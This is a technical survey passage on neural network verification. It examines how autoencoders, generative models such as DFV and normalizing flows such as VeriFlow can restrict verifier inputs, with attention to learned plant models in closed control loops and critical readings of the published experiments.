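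Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, prove, under a strict condition, that the error is large far from the data. Each latent unit measures how well an input fits a box of learned intervals, one for each variable. If an input lies beyond the intervals on every variable that the units constrain, its code collapses to a fixed value, and the error has a proven lower bound that grows with distance. The proof requires a decoder with limited sensitivity, and limiting it lowered the average ROC-AUC on six datasets from 0.908 to 0.851. The bound does not apply when only some variables are out of range, as when a car's speed is far too high but its position and heading are within their usual ranges. The units also use sigmoids and a softmax, so the network is not piecewise affine.

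### Little to compress in a plant state

An autoencoder detects anomalies because it cannot reconstruct every input accurately. Without a narrow bottleneck, the identity function minimises the reconstruction error, as *NAE, Statistically* points out. A ReLU network can represent the identity exactly, because $x=\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$, and this construction takes 16 hidden neurons for eight inputs. If the autoencoder learns the identity, its $2n$ inequalities exclude no inputs.

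The linear case shows why reconstruction error restricts images more than plant states. With $n$ inputs and $d$ latent variables, a linear autoencoder restricts the input in $n-d$ directions and leaves the other $d$ free. An image of 196 pixels compressed to ten numbers is restricted in 186 directions. A plant with six state variables and two actions gives $n=8$, and if the recordings vary in seven independent directions, the detector restricts only one. Compressing further makes the autoencoder reconstruct genuine data badly, so the engineer must raise $\varepsilon$ or accept more false rejections. Reconstruction error is therefore likely to work less well on a plant state than the digit experiments suggest.

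An autoencoder can compress the recordings more if they were all made under a single controller, because the two actions are then functions of the six state variables and the eight numbers lie on a six-dimensional surface. The detector would accept actions that resemble that controller's and reject others, which is reasonable if the plant model was trained only on that controller's actions.

Scoring whole transitions $(x,u,x')$ also helps. The state and action almost determine the next state, so the 14 numbers lie close to an eight-dimensional surface, which leaves six directions for the detector to restrict. In the query, $x'$ is the prediction $F(x,u)$, and the autoencoder acts much like a second plant model that $F$ has to match. This is similar to the ensemble disagreement used in reinforcement learning and has the same weakness. Two ReLU networks trained on the same recordings both become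 linear outside the recorded data, and they can agree on an extrapolation that the real plant does not follow.

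## Restricting inputs with a generative model: DFV (2021)

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) place a generative model in front of the network under verification, a method they call distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV). The generative model turns a short list of random numbers, the latent variables $z$, into an example that resembles the training data. The solver can therefore choose only among inputs that the generative model can produce, whereas an autoencoder in a query filters the inputs that the solver may try. The 2021 paper tests DFV on image networks, without a plant or feedback.

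DFV uses two kinds of generator. The first is the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is trained with its codes held close to a standard Gaussian. The second is the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish generated examples from real ones.

Let $N$ be the network, $M$ the generator with $d$ latent variables and $n$ outputs, $\varphi_X$ the condition on inputs and $\varphi_Y$ the condition on outputs. The original property is $\varphi_X(x)\rightarrow\varphi_Y(N(x))$ for all $x\in\mathbb{R}^n$. DFV replaces it with

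$$\forall z\in[-c,c]^d:\quad \varphi_X(M(z))\;\rightarrow\;\varphi_Y\bigl(N(M(z))\bigr).$$

The two networks in sequence form one ordinary network, so existing tools can run on it unchanged. If a tool finds a violating $z$, the counterexample is $M(z)$.

Toledo and colleagues call DFV the first model-based verification method for neural networks, but it had precursors. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) connected a generator to a classifier and estimated by sampling how often the classifier labels generated digits correctly, because a formal robustness check would have taken tens of thousands of solver runs. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) certified classifiers along interpolations between latent codes. DFV extends the idea to general properties over a box of latent values.

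### Generating compared with filtering

In conventional software verification, an environment model describes the inputs a program can receive. Toledo and colleagues set three requirements for one. It must be accurate, which means that it contains only feasible inputs if the goal is to find bugs, and all feasible inputs if the goal is a proof. It must be generative, meaning that a tool can execute, interpret or solve it to obtain feasible inputs. A verifier must also be able to encode it, for example as formulas for an SMT solver.

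DFV uses generators rather than out-of-distribution detectors because detectors generally cannot produce new data. This is a good reason for falsifiers, which search for violations, often by following gradients, but cannot prove that none exist. The falsifiers used in the DFV study could not require that a detector accept the input. The argument is weaker for complete solvers, because Xie and colleagues obtained accepted inputs by solving the constraints of an autoencoder, which meets the second requirement as worded.

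A generator still has practical advantages over a filter. The query contains a decoder but no encoder, and the search runs over $d$ latent variables instead of $n$ inputs. Bound propagation can start from the latent box, whereas with a filter it has to start from a box of raw inputs and exclude the parts that the filter rejects.

Neither approach meets the accuracy requirement for a proof, because nobody can show that a learned model contains every feasible input. Omitting a feasible input has the same effect as a detector wrongly rejecting one.

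### What the latent box contains

Verifiers need a bounded input set, but a Gaussian is unbounded. Toledo and colleagues start from the ball $\lVert z\rVert_2\le c$, which they describe as all points within $c$ standard deviations of the mean. The verifiers don't support the quadratic constraint that defines a ball, so DFV uses the smallest cube that contains it, $[-c,c]^d$, and a proof for the cube also covers the ball.

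They state that $c=5$ covers 99.99994% of the distribution, which is correct only for a single latent variable. With $d$ independent variables, the cube holds a share $(2\Phi(c)-1)^d$ of the probability, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The ball holds the probability that a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom is at most $c^2$. For $c=5$ this gives:

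| Latent variables | Cube | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99994% | 99.99994% |
| 8 | 99.9995% | 99.8% |
| 25 | 99.999% | 54% |
| 512 | 99.97% | practically 0% |

Unlike the ball, the cube that the tools search therefore comes close to the stated coverage even in high dimensions. With 25 latent variables, a random sample typically lies about 5 units from the centre, so almost half of all samples fall outside a ball of radius 5.

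The cube has the opposite problem of containing too much. With 25 latent variables, its corners are 25 away from the centre, and most of its volume lies at a distance of around 14, where random samples almost never fall. A solver searches these regions as thoroughly as any other. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) warns that models with Gaussian latent variables can produce garbage at extreme values, which makes a worst-case check meaningless. It proposes instead proving that the property holds with high probability over the latent variables.

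An engineer can keep the worst-case check but shrink the box. For 25 latent variables, $c=3.1$ is enough to hold 95% of the probability. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses a tighter shape. It groups latent samples by their associated driving action, keeps those within two standard deviations of the group's mean, and verifies the controller over the convex hull of each group. This removes the box's corners and needs only linear constraints, although a hull can still span a gap in the data.

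All these percentages describe the latent distribution. They equal shares of the real data only if the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly.

### The experiments

Toledo and colleagues ran four falsifiers and three verifiers on two networks, with 93 generative models in all. The first network classifies small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. Its 20 properties compare output scores. For example, one requires that a picture classified as a sneaker score closer to "sandal" than to "shirt". The second network, DroNet, has over 475,000 neurons and computes a drone's steering angle and collision probability from a camera image. Its ten properties limit the steering angle according to the collision probability. For example, when the probability is 10% or less, the drone may steer by at most 5 degrees.

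Toledo and colleagues ran all seven tools only on the clothing classifier, with a VAE small enough for every verifier to process. The VAE had two latent variables and 24 hidden neurons in the decoder, and the box used $c=3$. To judge a counterexample, they had a larger VAE reconstruct it 100 times and averaged the structural similarity between the image and its reconstructions. The median similarity was below 0.1 without DFV and above 0.6 with it. In the displayed images, the counterexamples that falsifiers found without DFV look like noise, while most of those found with DFV somewhat resemble boots, trousers or sandals.

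The similarity score is not fully independent of DFV's generative model. It comes from another VAE trained on the same kind of pictures, so images that a VAE can easily reproduce score higher. Counterexamples found with DFV tended to score higher than the median real test image, which is very unlikely to mean that they were more realistic than photographs.

Each tool made 100 runs, five for each property. The falsifiers found fewer violations with DFV. The strongest of them, projected gradient descent (PGD), found 85 without DFV and 71 with it. Toledo and colleagues attribute the general decline to the removal of irrelevant inputs. The counts in the appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* suggest another cause for two of the verifiers.

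| Verifier | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unknown | Timeouts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify, without DFV | 59 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| Neurify, with DFV | 7 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| VeriNet, without DFV | 49 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| VeriNet, with DFV | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| nnenum, without DFV | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| nnenum, with DFV | 64 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 11 |

Adding a decoder with just 24 hidden neurons made two of the three verifiers, Neurify and VeriNet, time out after one hour on most runs of this benchmark. Toledo and colleagues report that DFV had no major effect on running time, but they measured only the time to find a counterexample and left out the runs that never finished.

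Toledo and colleagues write in the main text that DFV let nnenum prove 25 problems that it couldn't prove otherwise, but the appendix lists exactly 25 nnenum results as "unknown" and none as proved. Either the table is mislabeled or the proofs don't exist, and the published figures don't show which. Even if the proofs are genuine, they cover only the images that two latent variables can describe.

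### How the result depends on the generator

Toledo and colleagues then tested 90 VAE configurations, using only PGD because the verifiers could not handle the larger models. With eight latent variables, the median similarity score rose from 0.58 for decoders with one hidden layer to 0.79 for those with four, while the number of counterexamples fell. They close by advising fewer layers for better counterexamples, which contradicts this result.

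The DFV study also varied the box size $c$ for one VAE with eight latent variables. PGD found violations in 25 of 100 runs at $c=0.25$ and in 95 at $c=1.25$. The smaller box holds only about 0.0002% of the latent probability. The classifier therefore violated many properties close to the centre of the latent space, so the extreme corners cannot explain the failures.

For DroNet, PGD found violations of all ten properties without a generator, of six with a VAE and of two with a GAN. The PGD results don't show whether the remaining properties hold on realistic images or the generator is unable to produce the images that violate them. Fijalkow and Gupta found that their results depended much less on the generator. They trained two GANs on separate halves of a digit dataset and obtained nearly the same scores for each classifier. However, both GANs had the same architecture and training method,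 and the digits are far simpler than street scenes.

A more capable generator should leave out fewer real inputs, but it makes proofs harder. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, measured the added difficulty on a classifier of 64×64-pixel face images. They placed three decoders of increasing depth, in turn, in front of the classifier. Each of their 100 queries covered only the path between the latent codes of two images, a far smaller set than DFV's box. The verifier decided every query with the shallowest decoder and left 7 undecided with the middle one. With the deepest, which produced the most realistic images by a standard measure, it left 58 undecided and proved none.

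DFV's remedy is to drop the decoder from the query, attach an invertible encoder to an intermediate layer of the network, and verify only the layers after it. On the same task, the verifier decided all 100 queries with this method, and proofs took at most a few seconds on average. But the set of inputs now depends on the network's own features, so it is no longer an independent description of the data. A small plant model may not need this remedy, since a decoder for eight variables can be much smaller than one for images of faces.

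### Valid inputs that a generative model misses

A decoder loses detail, so its output almost never matches a real image exactly. A proof over generated images therefore applies to real images only if the effect of that loss is bounded. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller's output on a reconstructed image differs from its output on the original by at most $\varepsilon$, and they aim for an $\varepsilon$ of about 1% of the output. If this holds for an image whose code lies in the verified region, and the proof leaves a margin of $\varepsilon$, the result also applies to that image. They can measure the difference on recorded images, but the bound remains an assumption for all others.

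A larger risk is that the model leaves out whole kinds of valid input. The evidence comes from VAEs used as filters. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) built a validator that rejects an image if the VAE gives it a low reconstruction probability. They set the threshold where it best separates the intended data from a dataset of a different kind. On average, the validator rejected 42% of the images that three test generators produced.

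Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared this validator and a second one, SelfOracle, with the judgement of 220 people. The validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, but the disagreements were concentrated in a few groups. One test generator altered handwritten digits, often so that the background was no longer fully black. People recognised 75 of these images as digits and judged 18 invalid. Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 65 of the 75 valid images, SelfOracle rejected 60, and both accepted all 18 invalid ones. Both also rejected all 46 valid house numbers that another generator drew in black and white. Dola and colleagues therefore probably report a higher share of invalid tests than people would find.

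SelfOracle's threshold, set from the training data, allowed a false rejection rate of only 0.01% on that data. A low rate on familiar data thus does little to prevent false rejections when valid inputs look different. DFV would probably exclude many of the same images, since a large reconstruction error suggests that the decoder cannot produce the input. However, the error may also result from the encoder mapping the input to a poor code.

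For a learned plant model, "valid" should mean that the model is accurate on the input. A person can read a digit on a grey background, but a network trained only on black backgrounds may fail on it, so rejecting the image could be right. It could also be right to reject a physically possible state that was absent from the plant model's training data. The harmful errors are rejections of states on which the model is accurate but which the generator cannot produce, and none of these image studies measures them.

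### Later steps of a closed loop

DFV can restrict the starting state of a closed loop without difficulty. An engineer trains a generator on recorded states and writes $x_0=M(z_0)$, and the solver searches over $z_0$. After that, the plant model computes every state, beginning with $x_1=F(x_0,\pi(x_0))$. A second generator placed in front of step 1 would replace this state with an unrelated one and break the trajectory. To restrict later states and keep the steps connected, the query needs a new latent variable and an equality constraint for each step:

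$$x_t=M(z_t),\qquad z_t\in[-c,c]^d\qquad (t=1,\dots,T-1).$$

If the generator produces state-action pairs, the same problem arises at step 0, because the controller has already fixed the action.

If there are fewer latent variables than state variables, the decoder's outputs form a surface with no volume, and states predicted by the plant model will almost always lie off it. Suppose a state has two variables, the decoder is $M(z)=(z,z)$ with $z\in[-1,1]$, and one step of the loop multiplies the first variable by 0.9 and the second by 0.8. A trajectory that starts at $(z_0,z_0)$ moves to $(0.9z_0,\,0.8z_0)$, which lies on the decoder's line only if $z_0=0$. The equality removes every trajectory except the one that starts at the origin, so the guarantee covers almost no trajectories, even though the states have moved only slightly off the line.

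The query therefore needs a tolerance, $\lVert x_t-M(z_t)\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon=0.05$ admits all starts at step 1, but at step 2 the two variables differ by $0.17\lvert z_0\rvert$ and only starts with $\lvert z_0\rvert\le0.59$ remain. By step 6 the limit on $\lvert z_0\rvert$ has fallen to 0.37. A tolerance of 0.135 would keep every start at all steps. The right tolerance depends on how far the loop carries states from the surface.

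Adding a tolerance turns the generator into a detector that accepts a state if some code in the box decodes to within $\varepsilon$ of it. An autoencoder tests only the code that its encoder outputs, so with the same decoder, tolerance and latent box, the generator accepts every state that the autoencoder accepts and possibly more. The query omits the encoder but adds $d$ variables per step, and it loses the reduction in search dimension that DFV offers for a single input.

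This formulation suits a detector used as an assumption, because the solver can search for the codes and the trajectory together. It works badly for a proof obligation, because finding a rejected state requires showing that no code decodes close to it. That puts a "for all" inside a "there exists", which standard network verifiers do not handle. The engineer can avoid this by using the encoder to supply a code. If that code lies in the box and decodes to within $\varepsilon$ of the state, the detector accepts the state. The check is then a test of an autoencoder's reconstruction error, with limits on its latent variables.

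A generator better suits loops where each step brings a new input from outside the plant model, such as the camera image in the verified loop of a taxiing aircraft. Another option is to keep the whole trajectory in latent coordinates. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) verifies a system in the latent space of an autoencoder, in one case compressing six dimensions to two. It enlarges the predicted regions to account for error and sorts states into those that certainly satisfy the property, those that certainly do not, and those left undecided. Later states then don't have to match a decoder output, but the proof requires sound bounds on the errors of the compressed dynamics. A normalizing flow also avoids the thin surface, because it has as many latent variables as inputs.

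## A normalizing flow built for verifiers: VeriFlow (2024 to 2026)

A normalizing flow fills the whole input space and gives every input a density, so an engineer can set the detector's threshold by the share of the data it should accept. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner designed the flow in *VeriFlow* (2024) for verification queries. A revised version with different experiments appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. Both versions test the flow on image classifiers, so every statement about closed loops below is an extrapolation.

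### Why an ordinary flow is hard to encode

Let $v=(x,u)$ be a state-action pair, $h$ the flow and $z=h(v)$ the latent point. The formula for a flow's density, known as the change-of-variables formula, becomes in logarithms

$$\log p(v)=\log p_0(h(v))+\log\lvert\det J_h(v)\rvert .$$

The second term corrects for stretching by $h$. If $h$ doubles the volume around $v$, the data density at $v$ is twice the latent density at $h(v)$.

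Most flows use affine coupling layers. Such a layer splits its input into two parts $a$ and $b$, copies $a$, and replaces $b$ by

$$b'=b\odot e^{s(a)}+t(a),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are networks and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The layer is easy to invert because $a$ is still available. But even if $s$ and $t$ are ReLU networks, the exponential and the product of two variables are not piecewise affine. A Gaussian base distribution adds the quadratic term $-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert_2^2$. A solver for linear arithmetic, such as Marabou, cannot process these terms, and Abu Zaid and colleagues note that solvers for nonlinear functions are slower.

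### A constant change of volume

VeriFlow uses additive coupling, which dates from an early flow called NICE. The layer copies $a$ and computes $b'=b+m(a)$ with a ReLU network $m$. Its Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ \partial m/\partial a & I\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is 1 everywhere. The layer shears the space without changing any volume.

Affine layers $v\mapsto LUv+c$ mix the inputs between couplings. Here $L$ is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, and $U$ is upper triangular with a nonzero diagonal, so the determinant of $LU$ is the product of the diagonal entries of $U$. Abu Zaid and colleagues explain why mixing is needed using the example of data whose variables are all independent. Under any permutation of these variables, the copied half carries no information about the other half, but an affine layer can combine them into correlated variables that the coupling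 can use. In the AAAI version, each coupling layer sits between an affine layer and its inverse, and a final affine layer sets the overall change of volume.

The complete flow is piecewise affine, and its Jacobian determinant has the same absolute value $\kappa$ everywhere. The density of $v$ therefore exceeds a threshold $t$ exactly when $p_0(h(v))>t/\kappa$. If $p_0$ depends only on the norm of $z$ and falls as the norm grows, this condition says that the norm is below some radius $r$:

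$$\{v:\;p(v)>t\}=\{v:\;\lVert h(v)\rVert<r\}=h^{-1}(\text{ball of radius } r).$$

To give this upper density level set the probability $q$, the engineer chooses $r$ as the value that the latent norm stays below with probability $q$. (The AAAI paper says in its section on robustness that the set contains a share $1-q$ of the dataset, which contradicts its own definition. The conference poster correctly gives the share as $q$.)

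Describing the round ball of a Gaussian requires a quadratic constraint. VeriFlow therefore uses base distributions that depend on the $L^1$ norm $\lVert z\rVert_1=\sum_i\lvert z_i\rvert$, whose balls have flat faces. An example is the Laplace distribution, with density $2^{-n}e^{-\lVert z\rVert_1}$ for $n$ inputs.

### One coupling layer with numbers

Suppose $v_1$ is a car's speed relative to the limit and $v_2$ is the braking command, both in scaled units. In the recordings, the driver doesn't brake below the limit and brakes by about twice the excess above it. A coupling layer with one ReLU neuron can represent this pattern:

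$$z_1=v_1,\qquad z_2=v_2-2\max(v_1,0).$$

With a Laplace base, a ball of radius $r$ in two dimensions holds the probability $1-(1+r)e^{-r}$, which is 80% for $r=3$. The detector with that radius gives these results:

| Speed $v_1$ | Braking $v_2$ | Latent point | $L^1$ norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | (−2, 0) | 2 | accepted |
| 2 | 4.5 | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | accepted |
| 2 | 0 | (2, −4) | 6 | rejected |

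A car that exceeds the limit without braking is missing from the recordings, and the detector rejects it. The query contains the neuron and the ball:

$$Y=v_1,\quad Y\le0\rightarrow X=0,\quad Y>0\rightarrow X=Y,\quad z_1=v_1,\quad z_2=v_2-2X,$$
$$-s_1\le z_1\le s_1,\qquad -s_2\le z_2\le s_2,\qquad s_1+s_2\le 3 .$$

The extra variables $s_1$ and $s_2$ are upper bounds on the absolute values. If the bounds sum to at most 3, so do the absolute values. Conversely, any accepted point satisfies the constraints with $s_i=\lvert z_i\rvert$. Encoding the ball for $n$ inputs takes $n$ extra variables and $2n+1$ linear inequalities, and adds no cases for the solver to try.

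A search for a rejected pair requires $\lVert z\rVert_1>r$. The loose bounds $s_i$ no longer help, because the solver could satisfy the constraint by making them large. It has to determine the sign of every $z_i$, which takes either one binary variable per input or $2^n$ separate queries with one linear inequality each (256 queries for eight inputs). A base distribution that depends on the maximum norm would need only $2n$ queries, or 16 for eight inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues considered this option, but their first trials suggested that such a flow would fit the data less well.

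### Starting states and later states

Like a decoder, the inverse flow $h^{-1}$ can generate the starting state of a closed loop, provided that the flow models states alone. At later steps, the query must instead pass the pair that the loop has computed through $h$ in a side network and constrain the result:

$$z_t=h(x_t,\pi(x_t)),\qquad \lVert z_t\rVert_1\le r .$$

This direction needs no more ReLU neurons than the other, because the inverse of $b'=b+m(a)$ is $b=b'-m(a)$, which contains the same network $m$. The inverse of an affine layer is also affine. A flow with three coupling layers of 100 neurons, the size used in the 2024 experiments, adds about 300 ReLU neurons for every step at which the query includes it. The autoencoder that Xie and colleagues put into a query had ten neurons.

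In return, the flow avoids two difficulties that a decoder causes at later steps. It needs no tolerance around a thin surface, and because every pair has exactly one latent point, a solver can prove acceptance by searching for a reachable pair with $\lVert h(v)\rVert_1>r$ and finding none.

### The verification experiments

| | 2024 preprint | AAAI version |
|---|---|---|
| Images | digits, 10×10 pixels | zeros, 28×28 pixels |
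| Flow | three coupling layers of 100 neurons | one coupling block |
| Property proved | every generated image counts as a zero | small changes never alter the class |
| Inputs covered | part of the 1% level set | a box with less than 1% of the level set |
| Solver time | seconds, up to a 200 s timeout | 3.7 s |

The preprint compares Marabou with ERAN, a bound propagation tool. For this comparison, Abu Zaid and colleagues chose a property that holds, so that the tools would be timed on proving it, not on quickly finding a counterexample. They joined the flow to classifiers with 1 to 15 layers. Both tools took time roughly proportional to the depth. Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN but still finished within seconds.

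The size of the input set mattered far more. When Abu Zaid and colleagues enlarged it for the shallowest classifier, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds, at least 10,000 times faster. They suspect that Marabou is fast on small sets because its preprocessing propagates bounds and settles most of the ReLU cases before the search begins. If so, the short times are weak evidence of how well the solver searches.

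ERAN's speed would help only partly in a closed loop, because it came from using the flow as a generator that starts from a small latent set. At later steps the flow acts as a filter, and bound propagation can use a filter only to discard sets that lie entirely outside the acceptance region.

The tool covered few inputs because it represents sets as zonotopes, which cannot represent an $L^1$ ball exactly in higher dimensions. The largest box that fits in the ball with sides parallel to the latent axes fills $n!/n^n$ of the ball's volume. This fraction is 0.24% in eight dimensions and about $10^{-42}$ in 100.

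For the AAAI version, Abu Zaid and colleagues asked when one proof over many images takes less time than a separate robustness proof for each image. With Marabou, their joint proof took as long as about 170 separate proofs. Since the test set has around 1,000 images per digit, they conclude that the joint proof could save time once about a fifth of those images need checking, though they say their times may be optimistic. The conclusion also assumes that the joint proof covers those images. Because Marabou behaved erratically with several networks in one query, they had to replace the level set with a small box inside it. If the "less than 1%" reported for this box refers to probability, it would cover fewer than ten of the 1,000 images.

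### The share that a plant model needs

A proof over 1% of the inputs may be a useful demonstration for a classifier, but in a closed loop a single rejected step removes the rest of the trajectory from the proof. To accept 95% of real 50-step trajectories in full, the detector must accept between 95% and 99.9% of state-action pairs, depending on how strongly the rejections cluster in the same trajectories.

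Such a level set is far larger than the 1% set. With eight inputs and a Laplace base, the radius is 2.9 for 1%, 13.1 for 95% and 19.6 for 99.9%. Volume grows with the eighth power of the radius, so the 95% set has about 175,000 times the volume of the 1% set, and the 99.9% set over four million times. Because the flow's determinant is constant, the same ratios hold in the space of states and actions. The preprint's timings suggest that an exact solver would have trouble with sets of this size, even before the query adds further time steps.

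### Unfamiliar inputs inside the level set

For the AAAI version, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested how well the real images, once mapped to the latent space, match the base distribution. The norms matched well. For the digit zero, the cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.0375, which is not statistically significant. The directions did not match, as only about half of the 784 latent variables were positive as often as negative, and the directions clearly failed a second test. They conclude that the level sets contain about the right share of real images but probably also some unfamiliar inputs, in directions where no real images lie.

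Their poster describes this overestimate as "admissible for verification". That is reasonable for a classifier, because extra inputs only make the property harder to prove. But for a learned plant model, the extra inputs are false acceptances, which can make the proof wrong about the real plant.

VeriFlow also proposes a recalibration in which the engineer maps held-out data to the latent space and picks the radius of the ball that contains the desired share. This controls false rejections even if the flow fits poorly, as long as future data resemble the held-out data, but it does not remove unfamiliar inputs from the ball.

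A solver is likely to find those inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues observed that solvers tend to return extreme points of the set, and that these often produced unrealistic images even within the 1% level set. The corners of an $L^1$ ball are points where one latent variable has the value $r$ and all others are zero, which random samples almost never resemble. As a remedy, they gave the norm a log-normal distribution, whose median is about 2.7 in any dimension. The table shows how far a corner lies from the centre, as a multiple of the largest coordinate that a sample of median norm has on average:

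| Level set | Inputs | Laplace | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 15 | 6 |
| 1% | 8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 100 | 23 | 44 |
| 95% | 8 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

The log-normal distribution helps for the 1% set, which Abu Zaid and colleagues used, but it makes the corners of the 95% set more extreme. A plant model needs the larger set, so a Laplace base looks like the better choice. The preprint's only low-dimensional results are consistent with this: on three artificial datasets with two variables, the log-normal base gave the worst likelihood every time. In both columns, the extremes of the 95% set are much milder with eight inputs than with 100, so a small state space reduces the problem but does not remove it.

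### Clusters and cycles

Every VeriFlow level set is connected and has no holes, whatever the data look like, because it is the image of a ball under a continuous invertible map, which preserves both properties. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* that a smooth flow with a constant determinant has exactly as many density peaks as its base distribution. When they trained such a flow on two clusters in the plane, it left a thin bridge of high density between the clusters and gave both the wrong density. A flow with a variable determinant had neither problem on the same data.

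For the drone recorded only in hover and cruise, the bridge is a set of states that the detector wrongly accepts. It can be so thin that random tests miss it, but a solver may still find a trajectory through it. The two-dimensional example shows that this failure doesn't require high dimension.

A limit cycle, a closed path that the plant repeats, causes a different difficulty. Suppose the states fill a ring in the plane with an inner radius of 0.9 and an outer radius of 1.1. If the level set covers the whole ring, it must also cover the hole, which has about twice the ring's area. If it leaves out the centre, it must have a gap somewhere in the ring. The gap may exclude only 1% of the recorded states, but every trajectory meets it once per cycle unless a time step jumps over it. A conditional proof over more than one cycle would then cover almost no trajectories. With more than two variables,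 the level set can go around the centre, but to contain the whole cycle it must also contain a surface that the cycle bounds.

The constant determinant also fixes how volume grows with probability. With the Laplace base and eight inputs, the 95% set has 175,000 times the volume of the 1% set, whatever the true ratio is for the data. Draxler and colleagues show that this prevents these flows from approximating every distribution, and suggest learning the distribution of the latent norm. The AAAI version does so with a mixture of gamma distributions. This corrects the volumes but can't split the ball or put a hole in it.

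To model a density with several peaks, Draxler and colleagues suggest a base distribution that also has several, but they leave this for future work. An engineer could also train one flow per operating mode and accept a pair if any flow accepts it. For example, two overlapping arcs, each with its own flow, can cover a ring without covering its hole. The query must then include a choice of flow at every step, which multiplies the number of cases to check.

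A result in the preprint points to another option. A leaky ReLU passes positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor $\alpha$, so it is invertible. Abu Zaid and colleagues show that a flow built from such neurons and affine layers still has a piecewise affine log-density under a Laplace base, although its determinant varies. The score is

$$-\log p(v)=\lVert h(v)\rVert_1+N(v)\log\tfrac1\alpha+\text{constant},$$

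where $N(v)$ is the number of neurons with a negative input. A mixed-integer encoding already has a binary variable for the sign of each neuron's input, so $N(v)$ is a sum of those variables and acceptance remains a linear constraint. The varying determinant could lower the density between two clusters. But the level set would no longer be the image of a ball, so a bound propagation tool could not start from one, and the experiments in the VeriFlow papers do not test this design.

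### Whether high density means familiar data

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) and Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) reported that flows trained on images can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their own training images. A detector with a density threshold accepts such images. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, that training on raw pixels steers a flow towards generic low-level regularities, and reports that detection improves markedly if the flow works on features from a pretrained network. Speeds, angles and forces have nothing like the texture of neighbouring pixels, so this cause should matter much less for a flow trained on plant data.

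The problem has other causes too. *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior* (de Bruin, 2024) studies it without images. De Bruin trained ordinary flows with affine coupling on Gaussian data, whose true density he could compute, and tested them on Gaussians with a different spread or position. The flows handled a change of spread well but overestimated the density of shifted data. In 20 dimensions, a shift of 0.25 was enough to separate the flow's log-densities completely from the true ones. When he also reduced the spread to three quarters, the flow's scores for the shifted data overlapped fully with those for the training data, so no threshold could separate them. The error was less noticeable in higher dimensions.

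These results are more worrying for control, because neither images nor a complicated architecture caused them. De Bruin did not test additive coupling, so the results may not fully apply to VeriFlow. An engineer can repeat his test on any flow by shifting held-out states slightly, so that they become physically impossible, and counting how many the detector still accepts.

Another objection, raised by Le Lan and Dinh in 2021, is that even a perfectly learned density is an unreliable guide to anomalies, because the ranking of points by density depends on the coordinates. Suppose the recordings have a density of 0.02 per m/s at a speed of 5 m/s and 0.04 at 30 m/s, so the higher speed is more familiar. An engineer might instead describe the same recordings by braking distance, which is $v^2/10$ metres at a deceleration of 5 m/s². A change of 1 m/s then corresponds to 1 metre at the low speed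 and 6 metres at the high speed, so the densities become 0.02 and 0.0067 per metre, and the lower speed is more familiar. A threshold between the two densities would accept only 30 m/s in the first case and only 5 m/s in the second.

This objection applies fully to a plant with few variables. Converting m/s to km/h or dividing each variable by its standard deviation is harmless, because it changes all densities by the same factor, but taking a logarithm or a square can change the acceptance region. The most defensible convention is to compute the density in the plant model's input coordinates, since a network's accuracy depends on how closely the training points cover its input space. This still gives no bound on the model's error.

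If a single deterministic controller produced the recordings, the state-action pairs lie on a surface without volume and have no density. A flow can then raise their likelihood without limit by stretching the space at right angles to the surface. The acceptance region becomes so thin that it excludes almost any action of a new controller. Abu Zaid and colleagues saw determinants explode in this way when they trained affine layers without regularization, and *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* counters this with a penalty on extreme determinants. Adding noise of a fixed size to the recordings also prevents the collapse. The noise size then determines how far from the recorded actions the detector still accepts, so the engineer should choose it based on what is known about the plant model's accuracy.

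The case for flows like VeriFlow rests partly on their performance as ordinary anomaly detectors. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* compares them with affine coupling flows on a mixture of two Gaussians in up to 128 dimensions. The latent norm of the constant-determinant flow ranked points almost in order of their true density in every dimension tested, but that of the affine coupling flow no longer did so at 128 dimensions. However, samples from the mixture rarely fall on a thin bridge between the clusters, so such a bridge would barely affect this comparison.

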